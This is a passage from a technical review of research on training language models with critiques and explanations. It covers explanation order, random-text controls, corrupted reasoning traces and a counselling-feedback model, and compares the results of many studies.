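The model then trains on the successful reply as a response to the original request, with the failed replies and critiques left out. Training also rewards the improved replies, so the model practises revising as well as answering. The requests came from the same collection of real user conversations that Bhaskar and colleagues used to reward thoughts before replies.

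The table shows averages over chat and writing benchmarks, judged by GPT-4o. The earlier critique method gives the model critiques of single replies but doesn't combine several failed attempts.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.30 | 53.95 |
| Reward only | 39.94 | 66.97 |
| Reward with earlier critique method | 40.92 | 66.96 |
| GOLF | 50.19 | 69.26 |

Llama's average score fell to 39.62 when Huang and colleagues removed the critiques and to 42.89 when they removed the other failed attempts, although one benchmark rose. The paper's text gives somewhat smaller drops, of 18.9 and 12.2 percent, than these averages imply. Without critiques, GOLF did no better than training with reward only. The model's revisions seem to have become useful training examples only when it was given some account of what was wrong.

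The size of GOLF's lead is uncertain. Almost half of its 9.27-point advantage over the earlier critique method on Llama comes from one result, a length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of 69.67 percent, against 43.31 for the earlier method. The unadjusted rates were much closer, at 53.42 and 47.45. In the paper's text, GOLF's AlpacaEval advantage over reward-only training is also given as 12.7 percent, far less than the adjusted rates imply. Without the adjusted win rate, GOLF still leads the earlier method by about 5.9 points. On Qwen, which started from a much higher score, it leads by 2.3.

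The critiques may also have carried knowledge from a stronger model. The judge could see GPT-4o's reply while it wrote each critique. It was instructed not to copy or paraphrase that reply, but advice to add a missing point can still reveal what GPT-4o's reply contained. The chat experiments had no condition with generic criticism, which would have helped show how much this mattered.

In a preliminary mathematics experiment, Qwen-3-8B retried 500 problems that it had failed four times. It solved none when told only that its solution was wrong. When it was shown its other failed attempts, 6.65 percent of its new solutions were correct, compared with 17 percent when it was given critiques from the larger model. Specific criticism helped the model revise, although the larger model could have supplied a step that the smaller one didn't know.

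The main mathematics experiments provide little evidence about the effect of critiques, because the "critique" in them is just a statement that the answer is wrong, followed by the correct answer.

After GOLF training, Llama remained much better at using criticism than at finding faults itself. On revision tasks in biology, chemistry and law, it met every requirement in 28.41 percent of cases when revising unaided and in 57.07 percent when given a checklist of what the answer should contain. The Falcon model had shown the same weakness.

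### Real critiques against generic ones

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tests more directly whether a critique's wording matters, but only in mathematics. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a solution and the teacher assigns a probability to each token in it. Training then raises the probability of tokens that the teacher rated as more likely than the student did.

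This works badly once the student has made a mistake, because the teacher tends to continue from it. The researchers had a teacher finish incorrect solutions to problems that it could usually solve. It was correct 82 percent of the time when it started from scratch, but only 29 percent of the time when it continued from late in the student's work. In 35 percent of those late continuations, it ended with the student's own wrong answer. Yet when the teacher was asked to criticise the work, 73 to 81 percent of the errors it listed were genuine.

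The researchers' method, CriticOPD, uses this ability. The teacher receives the correct answer and lists the errors in a failed solution. The student keeps its work up to the last error, reads the critique and rewrites the rest. The teacher then scores the rewrite with access to the critique, and the student trains on the rewrite without seeing the critique.

A student model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 50.08 on six mathematics benchmarks over three training runs with ordinary on-policy distillation, and 54.65 with CriticOPD. The results for the following variants are from one run each.

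| Feedback given for the rewrite | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Critique and correct answer | 54.57 |
| Critique only | 53.72 |
| Generic instruction to check the reasoning and redo it | 53.11 |
| Correct answer only | 48.67 |

The critique scored only 0.61 points higher than the generic instruction, and the researchers regard differences below about 0.5 as comparable to the variation between runs. The generic version still scored about three points higher than ordinary distillation. It also used the critic to decide where the student should resume, so the student benefited from the teacher's search for errors without being shown the critique. Most of the gain seems to come from choosing where the student resumes, with perhaps a little more from the explanation of the error.

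Giving the student only the correct answer produced a worse result than ordinary distillation. The researchers think the student learned to state answers without deriving them. If counselling feedback only contains the preferred wording, the student could similarly learn to ask questions that sound suitable without working out what the seeker needs.

The critique also helped the teacher score the rewrite. When only the student received the critique, the average fell from 53.72 to 52.53. With the critique, the teacher scored text that corrected an error much higher than text that continued it.

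CriticOPD uses an answer key to decide which solutions need criticism, and the critic sees the correct answer while looking for errors. For tasks without an answer key, the researchers suggest using a reward model or a critic that can judge correctness by itself. A critic of the helper's advice to drive over would have to judge it from the conversation alone.

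## Should the explanation come before the answer or after it?

An explanation placed after the answer can help only by changing the model's parameters during training. Wadhwa and colleagues compared the two orders on multiple-choice questions and found that explanations helped more when they came after the answer.

The teacher model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, received each question with its correct answer and generated a rationale. The students were GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, which have about 2 billion parameters or fewer. The questions came from CommonsenseQA, OpenbookQA (elementary science) and QuaRel (comparisons between physical situations). The table shows accuracy on CommonsenseQA, including results for a control in which the words of each rationale were shuffled.

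| Student | Answer only (%) | Explanation first (%) | Explanation after (%) | Shuffled, first (%) | Shuffled, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 63.1 | 67.2 | 70.9 | 34.6 | 69.6 |
| Phi-1.5 | 67.8 | 70.8 | 72.6 | 19.4 | 72.2 |
| Gemma-2B | 68.5 | 70.6 | 72.6 | 25.8 | 71.1 |

Explanation-after training did best in all nine pairings of student and dataset. On average it beat explanation-first training by 3.3 points and answer-only training by 8.3. Some of the gaps between the two orders were tiny, and GPT-2's on OpenbookQA was only about three questions out of 500. Explanation-first training also beat answer-only training in every pairing, so training on explanations helped in either order.

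The rationales may have made this an unusually weak test of putting the reasoning before the answer. One example asks whether a nerd or a bodybuilder is likely to pitch a baseball faster, and its rationale begins "The answer is B because". A student model that learns to write this before its final answer still chooses the answer before giving any reason.

A student model trained to explain after it answers can also stop generating once it has answered, so the explanation adds computation during training but not during use.

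### How an explanation can help after the answer

Shuffling the rationales made little difference when they came after the answer but lowered scores sharply when they came before it. On QuaRel, where guessing would score 50 percent, the three students trained with shuffled rationales before the answer scored between 20.5 and 45.3 percent. Scores that far below chance suggest that the students often failed to give a usable answer.

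Wadhwa and colleagues found similar evidence when they replaced between 10 and 90 percent of each rationale's tokens with a mask symbol. With 60 percent masked, explanation-first students did worse than answer-only students, and heavily masked training text led them to write long runs of mask symbols, often until they hit the length limit. Explanation-after students did better than answer-only students until more than 60 percent was masked, and then matched them. The poor performance of explanation-first students is therefore weak evidence about whether they needed coherent reasons, because they also had to generate damaged text before answering.

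A few words from each rationale helped about as much as the full rationale. The team estimated how strongly each token in a rationale influenced the answer of a GPT-2 model trained with explanations first. It kept the 15 most influential tokens from each rationale, which averaged 36 tokens, and put them after the answer. GPT-2 then scored 71.3 percent on CommonsenseQA. Words that people picked as important helped less, and the 15 words closest in meaning to the answer barely helped. The useful words seem to be those that connect the question to the answer, such as "strength" and "throw" in the baseball example.

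Extra computation doesn't fully explain the results either. When the team put meaningless tokens before the answer, GPT-2 did better than with answer-only training, but the gain levelled off at about 11 tokens and never matched the gain from real rationales.

Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, tested training with the explanation after the answer, using more repeated runs. They trained a model with 400 million parameters to label prompts as safe or unsafe. They used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. Adding a one-sentence reason after the verdict raised accuracy, averaged over the two labels, from 78.7 to 82.7 percent. Adding a fixed sentence of the same length instead gave 78.2 percent. Reasons taken from other prompts with the same label gave 81.1 percent, so over half of the gain didn't depend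 on the reason fitting the prompt.

The reasons also reduced false alarms on harmless prompts that look harmful, from 66.0 to 29.1 percent. But some of the gain in accuracy may come from a poorly chosen learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) for the comparison model, which scored 1.67 points higher when the team halved that rate. When the team trained all the parameters instead of using LoRA, the reasons added only 1.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

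Putting the explanation after the answer may work by directing training towards hard examples, an idea Alderete and colleagues credit to Chen and colleagues. A model that leans towards the wrong answer also gives a higher probability to reasons for that answer, so the recorded reasons for the correct one produce a higher loss. Alderete and colleagues did not test this mechanism in their experiment with substitute reasons.

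### Answers that have to be worked out

In their original work on chain-of-thought prompting, Wei and colleagues also tried putting the reasoning after the answer. They used LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, and changed only the solved examples in its prompt.

| Task | Answer only (%) | Reasoning first (%) | Reasoning after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K word problems | 6.5 | 14.3 | 6.1 |
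| Joining the last letters of two words | 5.8 | 77.5 | 0.0 |
| Judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 59.5 | 85.8 | 63.0 |

These results are compatible with those of Wadhwa and colleagues. Prompting doesn't change a model's parameters, so reasoning that comes after the answer can't act as a training signal. The tasks also differ in what they require. To join the last letters of "Lady Gaga", a model has to find "y" and "a" before it can write "ya", and writing them down makes the final step easy. Explanation-first training should have its clearest advantage on tasks like this, where the answer depends on intermediate results, and small student models have gained from it in arithmetic.

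An order test on such tasks would need suitable explanations, because seeing the answer first can affect what the teacher writes. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3-8B separately on two sets of its own correct solutions to 935 mathematics problems. It scored 95.1 percent on MATH-500 after training on solutions written without seeing the answer, and 78.9 percent after training on solutions written to reach an answer it had been shown.

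Explanations written after the answer could therefore make explanation-first training look worse than it is. This effect probably doesn't account for Wadhwa and colleagues' result, because Lee and colleagues found no such penalty on multiple-choice tests. The counselling data largely avoid the problem, since GPT-4 drafted each goal text before the alternative response.

### Both orders in one model

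A student model trained to explain first and one trained to answer first differ in their parameters as well as in what they read before answering. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) removed the difference in parameters by training each model on both orders and using the prompt to choose between them.

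The experiment used two 7-billion-parameter models that read both images and text. One task was to decide whether a picture supports a sentence, contradicts it or leaves the matter open. After training, both models did better on all three labels when they answered first. The lead ranged from 1.0 to 5.0 points on F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The parameters were the same in both conditions, so the lead can't come from a better training signal. Writing the explanation first seems to have made the answers slightly worse.

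Before training, one of the models, Qwen-VL, did much better on contradictions when it explained first (79.2) than when it answered first (52.1). After training, the order made little difference (87.4 and 88.4, respectively). Training may have taught the model to make a judgement directly that it previously had to write out. On a separate set of hard questions requiring outside knowledge, one model did better explaining first and the other did better answering first, but the set had only 70 questions.

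### Separate tasks for the answer and the explanation

A developer can also avoid choosing an order by training the answer and the explanation as separate tasks, as in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*. The teacher doesn't have to be very large. A student with 220 million parameters still did better with rationales from a 20-billion-parameter model than with ordinary fine-tuning.

Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) compared this arrangement with the other two in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*. They trained Qwen1.5 chat models on Chinese-language tasks such as reading comprehension and identifying a writer's stance. The table gives average scores over five tasks.

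| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 73.4 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Explanation first | 61.3 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Explanation after | 68.1 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| Separate tasks, one average loss | 70.5 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| Separate tasks, two average losses | 77.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |

Explanation-after training again beat explanation-first training, though the gap narrowed from 6.8 points in the smallest model to 2.9 in the largest. But here both did worse than answer-only training. The only method that consistently beat answer-only training computed the average loss for the answer tokens and for the explanation tokens separately, then added the two. For one example, with |y| answer tokens and |r| explanation tokens, the loss is

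L = −(1/|y|) log p(y | x) − (1/|r|) log p(r | x)

Shi and colleagues argue that in the other methods, long rationales dominate the average, so the student doesn't learn the short labels well enough. This can't fully explain why their results differ from those of Wadhwa and colleagues, whose students gained from 36-token rationales attached to one-letter answers. The imbalance should matter less in counselling, where replies and explanations are closer in length, but a developer could still average the two separately to stop the explanation from dominating.

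Separate training also changes what the student has to learn. In explanation-after training, the student sees the correct answer before it predicts the reasons. With separate tasks, it has to predict the reasons from the question alone, which may require it to work out the answer. Shi and colleagues' experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because how they averaged the loss also affected the results.

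### From labels to longer text

All of these comparisons of trained students use short answers, but a translation experiment gives some evidence about longer ones. In *Boosting LLM Translation Skills Without General Ability Loss via Rationale Distillation*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had a chat model comment on each human translation in its training data, for example with a note on grammar or an alternative wording. They then trained the same model on the translations, each followed by its comment.

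The comments made little difference to the translations. Mistral-7B's quality score for translating out of English was 84.39 when trained with comments and 84.31 without. But the comments preserved the model's ability to chat. Its MT-Bench score was 7.67 out of ten before training, 1.94 after training on translations alone and 7.57 after training on translations with comments. With comments by a much larger model, Llama-3-70B, the score was 7.00, so part of the benefit came from training the model on its own kind of writing.

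This matters for a dialogue system that has to learn a narrow skill without losing its general ability to converse. But the study didn't test putting the comments before the translation, so it can't show whether they had to come after it.

Some evidence also comes from models that judge text. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports that a prompted judge with 32 billion parameters agreed more with human raters when it gave its score before its explanation. Stopping at the score also cut each judgement from about 150 tokens to 10. Reasoning may be more useful when the judge is trained on it. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025) found that a model trained on both reasoning and ratings did better on several rating tasks than one trained on ratings alone. That comparison didn't test whether the reasoning would have worked as well after the rating.

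### An order test for counselling feedback

The counselling-feedback model already uses both orders, because its goal text comes after the verdict and before the alternative response. The verdict is a label, so the classification results suggest that it is reasonable to put the goal text after it. These results are much weaker evidence about where the goal text should go relative to the alternative response, which the model has to compose.

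To test that part of the order, a team could start from the same Llama-2 model and train four versions on the same verdicts, goal texts and alternative responses:

- reply only, with the goal text removed
- goal text, then reply
- reply, then goal text
- reply and goal text as separate tasks.

Experts would see only the replies. If the goal-after and goal-first versions did equally well and both beat the reply-only version, training on goals would be enough to improve the replies, and a chatbot could skip writing the goal. If only the goal-first version improved, the model would need to write something before the reply. If the goal-after version did best, the goals the model writes would probably be making its replies worse. A fifth version, trained on both orders as in Liang and colleagues' experiment, could check this by generating both orders with the same parameters.

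The test would need many replies, since even 400 conversations gave only a borderline result in the rules-of-thumb experiment. The counselling team's 67 test conversations contain 809 helper messages. If the same share needs improvement as in the training data, about 340 would need an alternative response. That might be enough to detect a moderate difference, but messages from the same conversation aren't independent.

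Nobody appears to have published a test comparing the two orders. In *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, every version that uses a strategy puts it before the reply. Bhaskar and colleagues had no version that put the copied plan after the reply, so some of their gain from plans could have come from the training signal rather than from putting the plan first.

A tool that trains counsellors could show the goal before the reply, even if the model generated the reply first. But a goal generated after the reply may only be a justification for it. If the model generated a reply advising the man to drive over and see his brother, it could then generate the goal of encouraging direct action, and a novice would learn a plausible reason for poor advice.

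## Does it matter what the explanation says?

When a model is trained to rate conversations, adding random words to the scores can bring up to about half the benefit of adding real explanations. Shah and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, an open model, to score conversations on how natural, comprehensive and on-topic they were. They trained one version on the scores alone, another on the scores with a short explanation attached to each, and five more on the scores with different kinds of random text.

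The conversations came from six public datasets, including chatbot exchanges, questions about products and film dialogue. Three language models scored each conversation under four prompts and explained their scores. The team averaged the 12 scores and had one of the models merge the 12 explanations. The paper's abstract calls the explanations human-written, but this procedure used only models.

The version trained with explanations had a lower test loss on the scores in all 18 pairings of dataset and quality. After one pass through the data, its squared error was also lower in 17 pairings and tied in the other.

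### Random words in place of reasons

For the random-text test, Shah and colleagues combined the six datasets and measured errors in the naturalness scores. They also used a reference set of 500 conversations that two experts had rated identically. On that set, explanations cut the mean squared error for naturalness from 0.0175 to 0.0117, but for comprehensiveness only from 0.0151 to 0.0147.

On the reference set, both students seem more accurate on naturalness than the labels they learned from, which is puzzling. Those labels were averaged scores, and their error against the experts' ratings was 0.0310. Errors in labels can cancel out during training, but it's also possible that the team compared the students with model-written scores on this set.

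The table averages the naturalness errors over the reference set and the six datasets.

| Text attached to the score | Mean squared error | Share of the real explanations' benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0179 | 0% |
| Words from a dictionary | 0.0168 | 21% |
| Words from all the explanations | 0.0154 | 45% |
| The same, with common words more often | 0.0160 | 35% |
| Words from explanations with the same score | 0.0150 | 53% |
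| The same, with common words more often | 0.0159 | 37% |
| Real explanations | 0.0124 | 100% |

Dictionary words produced about a fifth of the benefit, although on three of the seven test sets they did no better than scores alone. Words from the explanations produced more, even in random order. Roughly half of the benefit required real sentences. The effect reportedly held across training seeds (the random starting points of a run), but these figures have no error ranges, so the small differences between the random versions may be due to chance.

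A fixed sentence brought no gain in Alderete and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because a model soon learns to predict it. Random words still had some effect, possibly because they stay unpredictable.

Shah and colleagues suggest that, besides acting as regularisation, the extra text encourages more computation inside the model. But they describe the explanations as attached to the scores, which suggests that the score came first and that computation on later words couldn't have improved it. Random words before the score would probably have done harm, as Wadhwa and colleagues' shuffled rationales did.

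The evidence for regularisation is better. The models trained only on scores often began to overfit after the first pass through the data, with their test loss rising as they fitted the training examples more closely. For the models trained with explanations, test loss stayed stable over several passes.

The team also tried two kinds of real explanation. One gave reasons for the score, such as repetitive phrasing, and the other explained how confident the model was in the score. Both worked about equally well, and both usually included the overall judgement. For example, an explanation of high confidence might describe a reply as clearly unnatural. Explanations cut to between 25 and 50 words, which tended to open with the overall judgement, also worked about as well as full ones. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from restating the score in words.

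Length may matter more for smaller models. *Show Me How It's Done*, which fine-tuned models with as few as 60 million parameters, reports that detailed explanations helped the smaller ones most. Larger models gained nearly the same amount from explanations of any form or length.

### Explaining how counsellors handle resistance

Explanations also helped a model judge real counselling. For *Multi-dimensional Assessment and Explainable Feedback for Counselor Responses to Client Resistance*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,836 moments when clients in Chinese online counselling pushed back against the counsellor's direction, along with the counsellor's next message each time.

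In one example, a client blames their feelings on a mother who doesn't act "like a normal person", and the counsellor replies, "Maybe it's just her way." The annotators explained that the reply defends the mother or plays down the harm, and so sets the counsellor against the client. They rated it as showing no alignment with the client's position.

The annotators rated whether each reply showed four qualities not at all, weakly or strongly, and explained every rating. The paper's main account describes them as licensed counsellors with over ten years' practice, but its introduction refers to trained psychology students. The team then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without the explanations. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the three rating levels.

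| Quality of the counsellor's reply | Ratings only | Ratings and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for autonomy | 73.2 | 80.9 |
| Alignment with the client's position | 70.2 | 77.6 |
| Emotional resonance | 73.2 | 77.3 |
| Direction of the conversation | 73.2 | 77.9 |

The gains range from 4.1 to 7.7 points. Accuracy rose less, by 3.2 to 3.7 points. The team repeated the training five times, holding out a different fifth of the data each time. Emotional resonance scores varied between these runs by about as much as the explanations raised them, so that gain is the least certain.

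The ratings-only model's learning rate was also half that of the other model. The team may have found that this rate worked better for that model, but the difference makes it harder to credit the whole gain to explanations. The team also seems to have used the held-out fifth both to choose the best version of each model and to test it, which would inflate both models' scores.

No version of the model was trained on random explanations or ones taken from other replies, so the experiment can't show whether the content of the explanations mattered. Going by the random-word results, some of the gain would probably remain without relevant content. But these explanations quote the counsellor's words and describe their effect on the client, so they contain more than a rating restated in words. If swapping explanations between replies with the same rating removed most of the gain, that would be good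 evidence that a model can learn from an expert's reasoning about a particular conversation.

The team also tested the model's feedback on 43 novice counsellors, who wrote replies to ten resistant clients and then revised them. A randomly chosen group saw the model's ratings and explanations before revising, and their replies improved more than the other participants' replies on all four qualities. But the same model graded the replies, so a participant could score higher by learning what the model rates highly. The group also saw the ratings and explanations together, so the trial can't separate their effects. Several participants asked for example replies, which the counselling-feedback model already provides.

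### Wrong numbers and scrambled steps

An explanation can be fluent but wrong. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested how much this matters by damaging worked solutions to mathematics problems. They started with 4,618 correct solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that reasons at length, checks its work and sometimes changes its approach. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct separately on the original solutions and on each damaged set. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

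| Training solutions | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the model before training) | 56.7 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| Solutions that reach a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| Half of the digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70 percent of the digits replaced | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced | 2.7 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted | 49.5 |

Training on solutions with wrong answers improved the model two-thirds as much as training on correct ones, and training on solutions with 70 percent of their digits replaced improved it over half as much. Shuffling the steps eliminated the gain. Training on only the final write-up, without the reasoning before it, made the model worse than it was before training, even though the write-up still explained the solution step by step.

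Li and colleagues conclude that a solution's structure matters and the content of its steps matters little. The finding about structure is better supported. Shuffling the steps lowered the score on MATH-500 by 7.4 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation because the test has 500 problems. The smaller differences are less reliable. Training on wrong answers lowered the average score by 3.2 points, but most of that comes from a ten-point drop on AIME24, or three of its 30 problems. Removing a fifth of phrases such as "wait" also lowered the average more than removing all of them, which suggests that differences of a few points can arise by chance.

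A solution can also reach a wrong answer because of one mistake, with every other step sound, so training on such solutions isn't the same as training on bad reasoning. The model already solved more than half of the test problems before this training, so it probably didn't need to learn arithmetic from the examples. It may have learned a habit of checking and reconsidering. When every digit in the training examples was random, the model seems to have learned to write random digits.

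A solution's meaning also depends on the order of its steps. "So the total is 11" makes little sense before the step that calculates the total. In counselling, the goal and the critique in a goal text also have to fit together. A model that already writes decent replies might learn from imperfect goal texts to consider the seeker's needs before answering. The mathematics results make this plausible, but a wrong goal may do more harm than a wrong digit because it can change the whole reply rather than just one line.

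### Search records from the wrong maze

Models that start with no knowledge at all allow a cleaner test, because they can't fall back on what they already know. For *Beyond Semantics*, researchers trained models with 500 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Before each path, the training text contained a record of a standard search method called A*. This method repeatedly examines the cell with the lowest value of

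f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of steps taken to reach cell n and h(n) is an estimate of the steps still needed. Each line of the record gives a cell's position and both numbers. A program can therefore check every line that a model writes, which isn't possible with ordinary prose.

Models trained on these records were much better at finding paths than models trained on the paths alone. The researchers then paired each maze in the training data with the record of a different maze, so the positions and numbers had nothing to do with the problem. Models trained on these mismatched records did about as well as those trained on the right ones, and better on kinds of mazes they had not seen in training.

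Even the models trained on correct records often wrote an invalid record and then a correct path. Reward training improved the paths without consistently making the records more valid. The length of a record had little to do with how hard the maze was to solve. *Position* (2025), an essay by some of the same researchers, suggests that a consistent pattern in the training text may matter more than what the text means.

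These results show that text can help even when it isn't about the problem. But a model trained on swapped records can learn to ignore their content, so the invalid records that the other models wrote are better evidence that a model can answer correctly without writing correct reasoning.

Unlike a maze model, which learns what a coordinate means only from its training, a dialogue model starts from a language model that has already learned what words like "ask an open question" mean. In ordinary text, a reply often follows such words. A dialogue model may therefore follow its explanations more closely from the start, which could help or hurt.

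### Mismatched explanations in a prompt

Swapped explanations usually do harm when they appear only in a prompt, with no training involved. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) gave four models prompts containing six solved examples, each with an explanation. The models then answered questions from six datasets on subjects such as everyday knowledge, sarcasm and arithmetic.

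Swapping explanations between examples from the same dataset lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on average when the answering model had written them, and by 10.2 points when GPT-4o-mini had. The baseline used matching explanations selected for faithfulness, meaning how well they reflected the model's behaviour. Selecting for faithfulness had raised accuracy by only about one point for the models' own explanations, so it probably explains little of the drop.

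The effect of swapping explanations varied widely. Swapping the models' own raised accuracy on the sarcasm questions by 6.3 points, while swapping GPT-4o-mini's lowered accuracy on simple logic by 18.1. Explanations from a different dataset lowered accuracy on all six datasets, by an average of 7.5 points, but the models still answered many questions correctly.

An older prompting study helps explain why a wrong explanation is sometimes harmless. In *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning*, Ye, Iyer and colleagues (2022) gave OpenAI's text-davinci-002 examples with wrong steps and answers. One example had "y" as the last letter of "Bill".

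| Examples in the prompt | Joining last letters (%) | School mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 16.0 | 26.5 |
| Correct explanations | 100 | 57.5 |
| Explanations with wrong steps and answers | 99.5 | 16.5 |
| Explanations from other examples | 13.0 | 34.5 |

On the letter task, the wrong examples still showed the procedure, and the model could find the letters itself. Explanations taken from other examples did not help because they were about different words. In mathematics, wrong steps did more harm than leaving out the explanations.

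Bad explanations probably affect prompted and trained models differently because a prompt contains much less evidence than a training set. With only six examples, a model has little to show it how the explanations relate to the answers, and it may follow a bad one. Over thousands of training examples, it can learn which parts of the text predict the answer and ignore the rest. So even if bad explanations harm a prompted model, a developer can't assume they will harm a trained one as much.

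### Does the answer depend on the explanation?

A model can benefit from explanations in training and still ignore the one it has just written. Its answer depends most clearly on an explanation when someone else supplies it. Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, fine-tuned a small version of Google's T5 to answer questions about everyday knowledge, with human explanations in the input.

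On one dataset, giving the model explanations along with the questions raised accuracy from 57.2 to 98.9 percent. The people who wrote the explanations knew the correct answer and discussed every option, so the explanations nearly gave the answer away. When the researchers removed them at test time, the model did worse than one trained without explanations. More training examples hardly helped, so the model seems to have learned to find answers in the explanations but little about the questions themselves.

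The student models in Kapusuzoglu and colleagues' study also had critiques in their input during training but not afterwards, yet their mathematics scores rose. A critique of a wrong draft may reveal less than an explanation of the right answer, so the student still has to learn how to solve the problem. A counselling model trained with expert goals in its input might or might not improve, depending on how much of the reply the goals reveal.

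Models that explain before they answer have to rely on their own explanations. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a larger DeepSeek model's reasoning about questions from US medical licensing exams. To see when the trained model settled on an answer, they stopped its reasoning at successive points, asked for the answer and recorded the probability it gave each option.

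Before any reasoning, the probability of the student's eventual answer averaged 0.75 in the original model and 0.64 in the trained one. The lowest probability during the reasoning also fell, from 0.69 to 0.49, and the trained student settled on its answer slightly later. Its answer therefore seems to depend more on what it writes. If training had taught it to pick an answer and then justify it, the probability before reasoning should have risen. Still, 0.64 is high for a question with four options, so the trained student often leans strongly towards an answer before giving any reasons.

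The reasoning itself became less accurate. A judge model checked each step separately for factual errors and was told to ignore tone and confidence. The table compares the student before and after training.

| Measure | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 72.9 | 76.3 |
| Steps with an error, according to the judge model | 30.6 | 50.3 |
| Steps with an error, when both versions answered correctly | 22.1 | 37.5 |
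| Steps with an error, according to a clinician | 27.4 | 40.7 |

The clinician checked 150 steps, including some from the teacher, without knowing which model had written them. Only 2.4 percent of the teacher's steps contained an error, so the student did not simply copy the teacher's mistakes. The student was least reliable when suggesting possible diagnoses. The judge found errors in 61.8 percent of those steps after training.

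The answers could improve without better reasoning because the correct option was often already among the student model's most common answers. Jiang and colleagues took the most common of 64 sampled answers to each question, and found that training corrected 159 questions and turned 40 correct answers wrong. In 123 of the 159, the correct option had been the second most common answer before training. A modest shift towards that option was enough to correct the result, and it didn't require every medical claim in the explanation to be true.

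The error rate rose less in larger students, however, and did not rise on school science questions, where the reasons are short and closely tied to the answer. Mistral-7B, which began with much weaker medical knowledge, improved in both its answers and its steps. Jiang and colleagues think the risk is greatest when a short answer leaves most of the explanation unchecked and the student is good enough to imitate an expert's style. A verdict on a counsellor's message is a short answer of this kind, so checking only the verdicts could miss a decline in the quality of the goal texts that novices read.

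In dialogue, replies got worse when Zhou and colleagues swapped the facts a model used, and when a model tested on ESConv used random strategies, so explanations can affect what a model writes next. But both models were small, and their explanations were a fact or a single label. The counselling-feedback model writes longer goal texts, and its replies didn't always follow them.

Its developers could measure this dependence without training another model or hiring raters. For a conversation x with recorded goal text r and reply y, they could take a goal text r′ from a conversation that calls for something different and calculate

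D = log p(y | x, r) − log p(y | x, r′)

If D is close to zero across many conversations, the model's replies hardly depend on the goal text. A large positive D would show that they do depend on it, but experts would still have to judge whether the goals lead to better replies. Because the annotators wrote or approved each reply to fit its goal, part of D may come from wording that r and y share. D should therefore be compared with its value for a model trained without goal texts, which would show how large that part is.

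## When does an explanation make a small model worse?

Zhu and colleagues found that Llama-2 7B was less accurate on 11 of 18 tasks when trained to explain before answering than when trained on answers alone. For each task, they collected 20,000 examples with explanations written by GPT-3.5, going through the questions repeatedly to reach that number. At test time, they scored the most common of the trained model's ten answers to each question. The paper came out in 2025, but the work was done in January 2024, so its models are several generations old.

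Accuracy rose by more than 40 points on all four sets of mathematics problems, including 50.9 points on GSM8K. It also rose on two sets of school science questions. Most of the other tasks require a quick judgement about a short text, such as its topic or whether it is positive or negative. On QQP, where the student decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, explanations lowered accuracy by 9.2 points.

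### Accuracy and confidence

Explanations did better on calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Zhu and colleagues measured confidence by agreement among the ten answers, so seven matching answers mean 70 percent confidence. They sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

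Here group m contains nₘ of the N answers, and a perfectly calibrated model scores zero. The error was lower with explanations than without them on 12 of the 18 tasks. On the five tasks where explanations helped most, the error averaged 0.506 after answer-only training and 0.059 after explanation-first training. The untrained model, given a plain prompt, had averaged 0.122, so answer-only training had made the student model severely overconfident.

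The two effects moved together across tasks. The fitted line is

reduction in ECE = 0.7479 × gain in accuracy + 0.0456

which reaches zero at a loss of about six points of accuracy. Explanations could therefore make a student slightly less accurate and still improve its calibration. Part of this relation is automatic, though. If a model gives the same answer all ten times, its calibration error equals its error rate, and anything that makes it more accurate also makes it better calibrated.

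A counselling tool could use such votes to decide which verdicts, though not which replies, a supervisor should check.

### Why the explanations did harm

Zhu and colleagues ran their blank-text control on three tasks to see whether writing anything before the answer did harm. They used 38 placeholders for QQP, 55 for deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and 32 for working out which person a sentence refers to, matching the average length of the real explanations for each task. Accuracy returned to about the answer-only level, so the harm came from the content of the explanations, not their format or extra length.

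A real explanation can do harm by being wrong, or by taking up more of the training than a row of placeholders would, because it is harder to predict. Shi and colleagues blamed the second problem for their own poor results with explanations. Swapped explanations would have helped to separate these effects. The team that used placeholders didn't try them on mathematics, so we can't tell from this control what produced the gains there.

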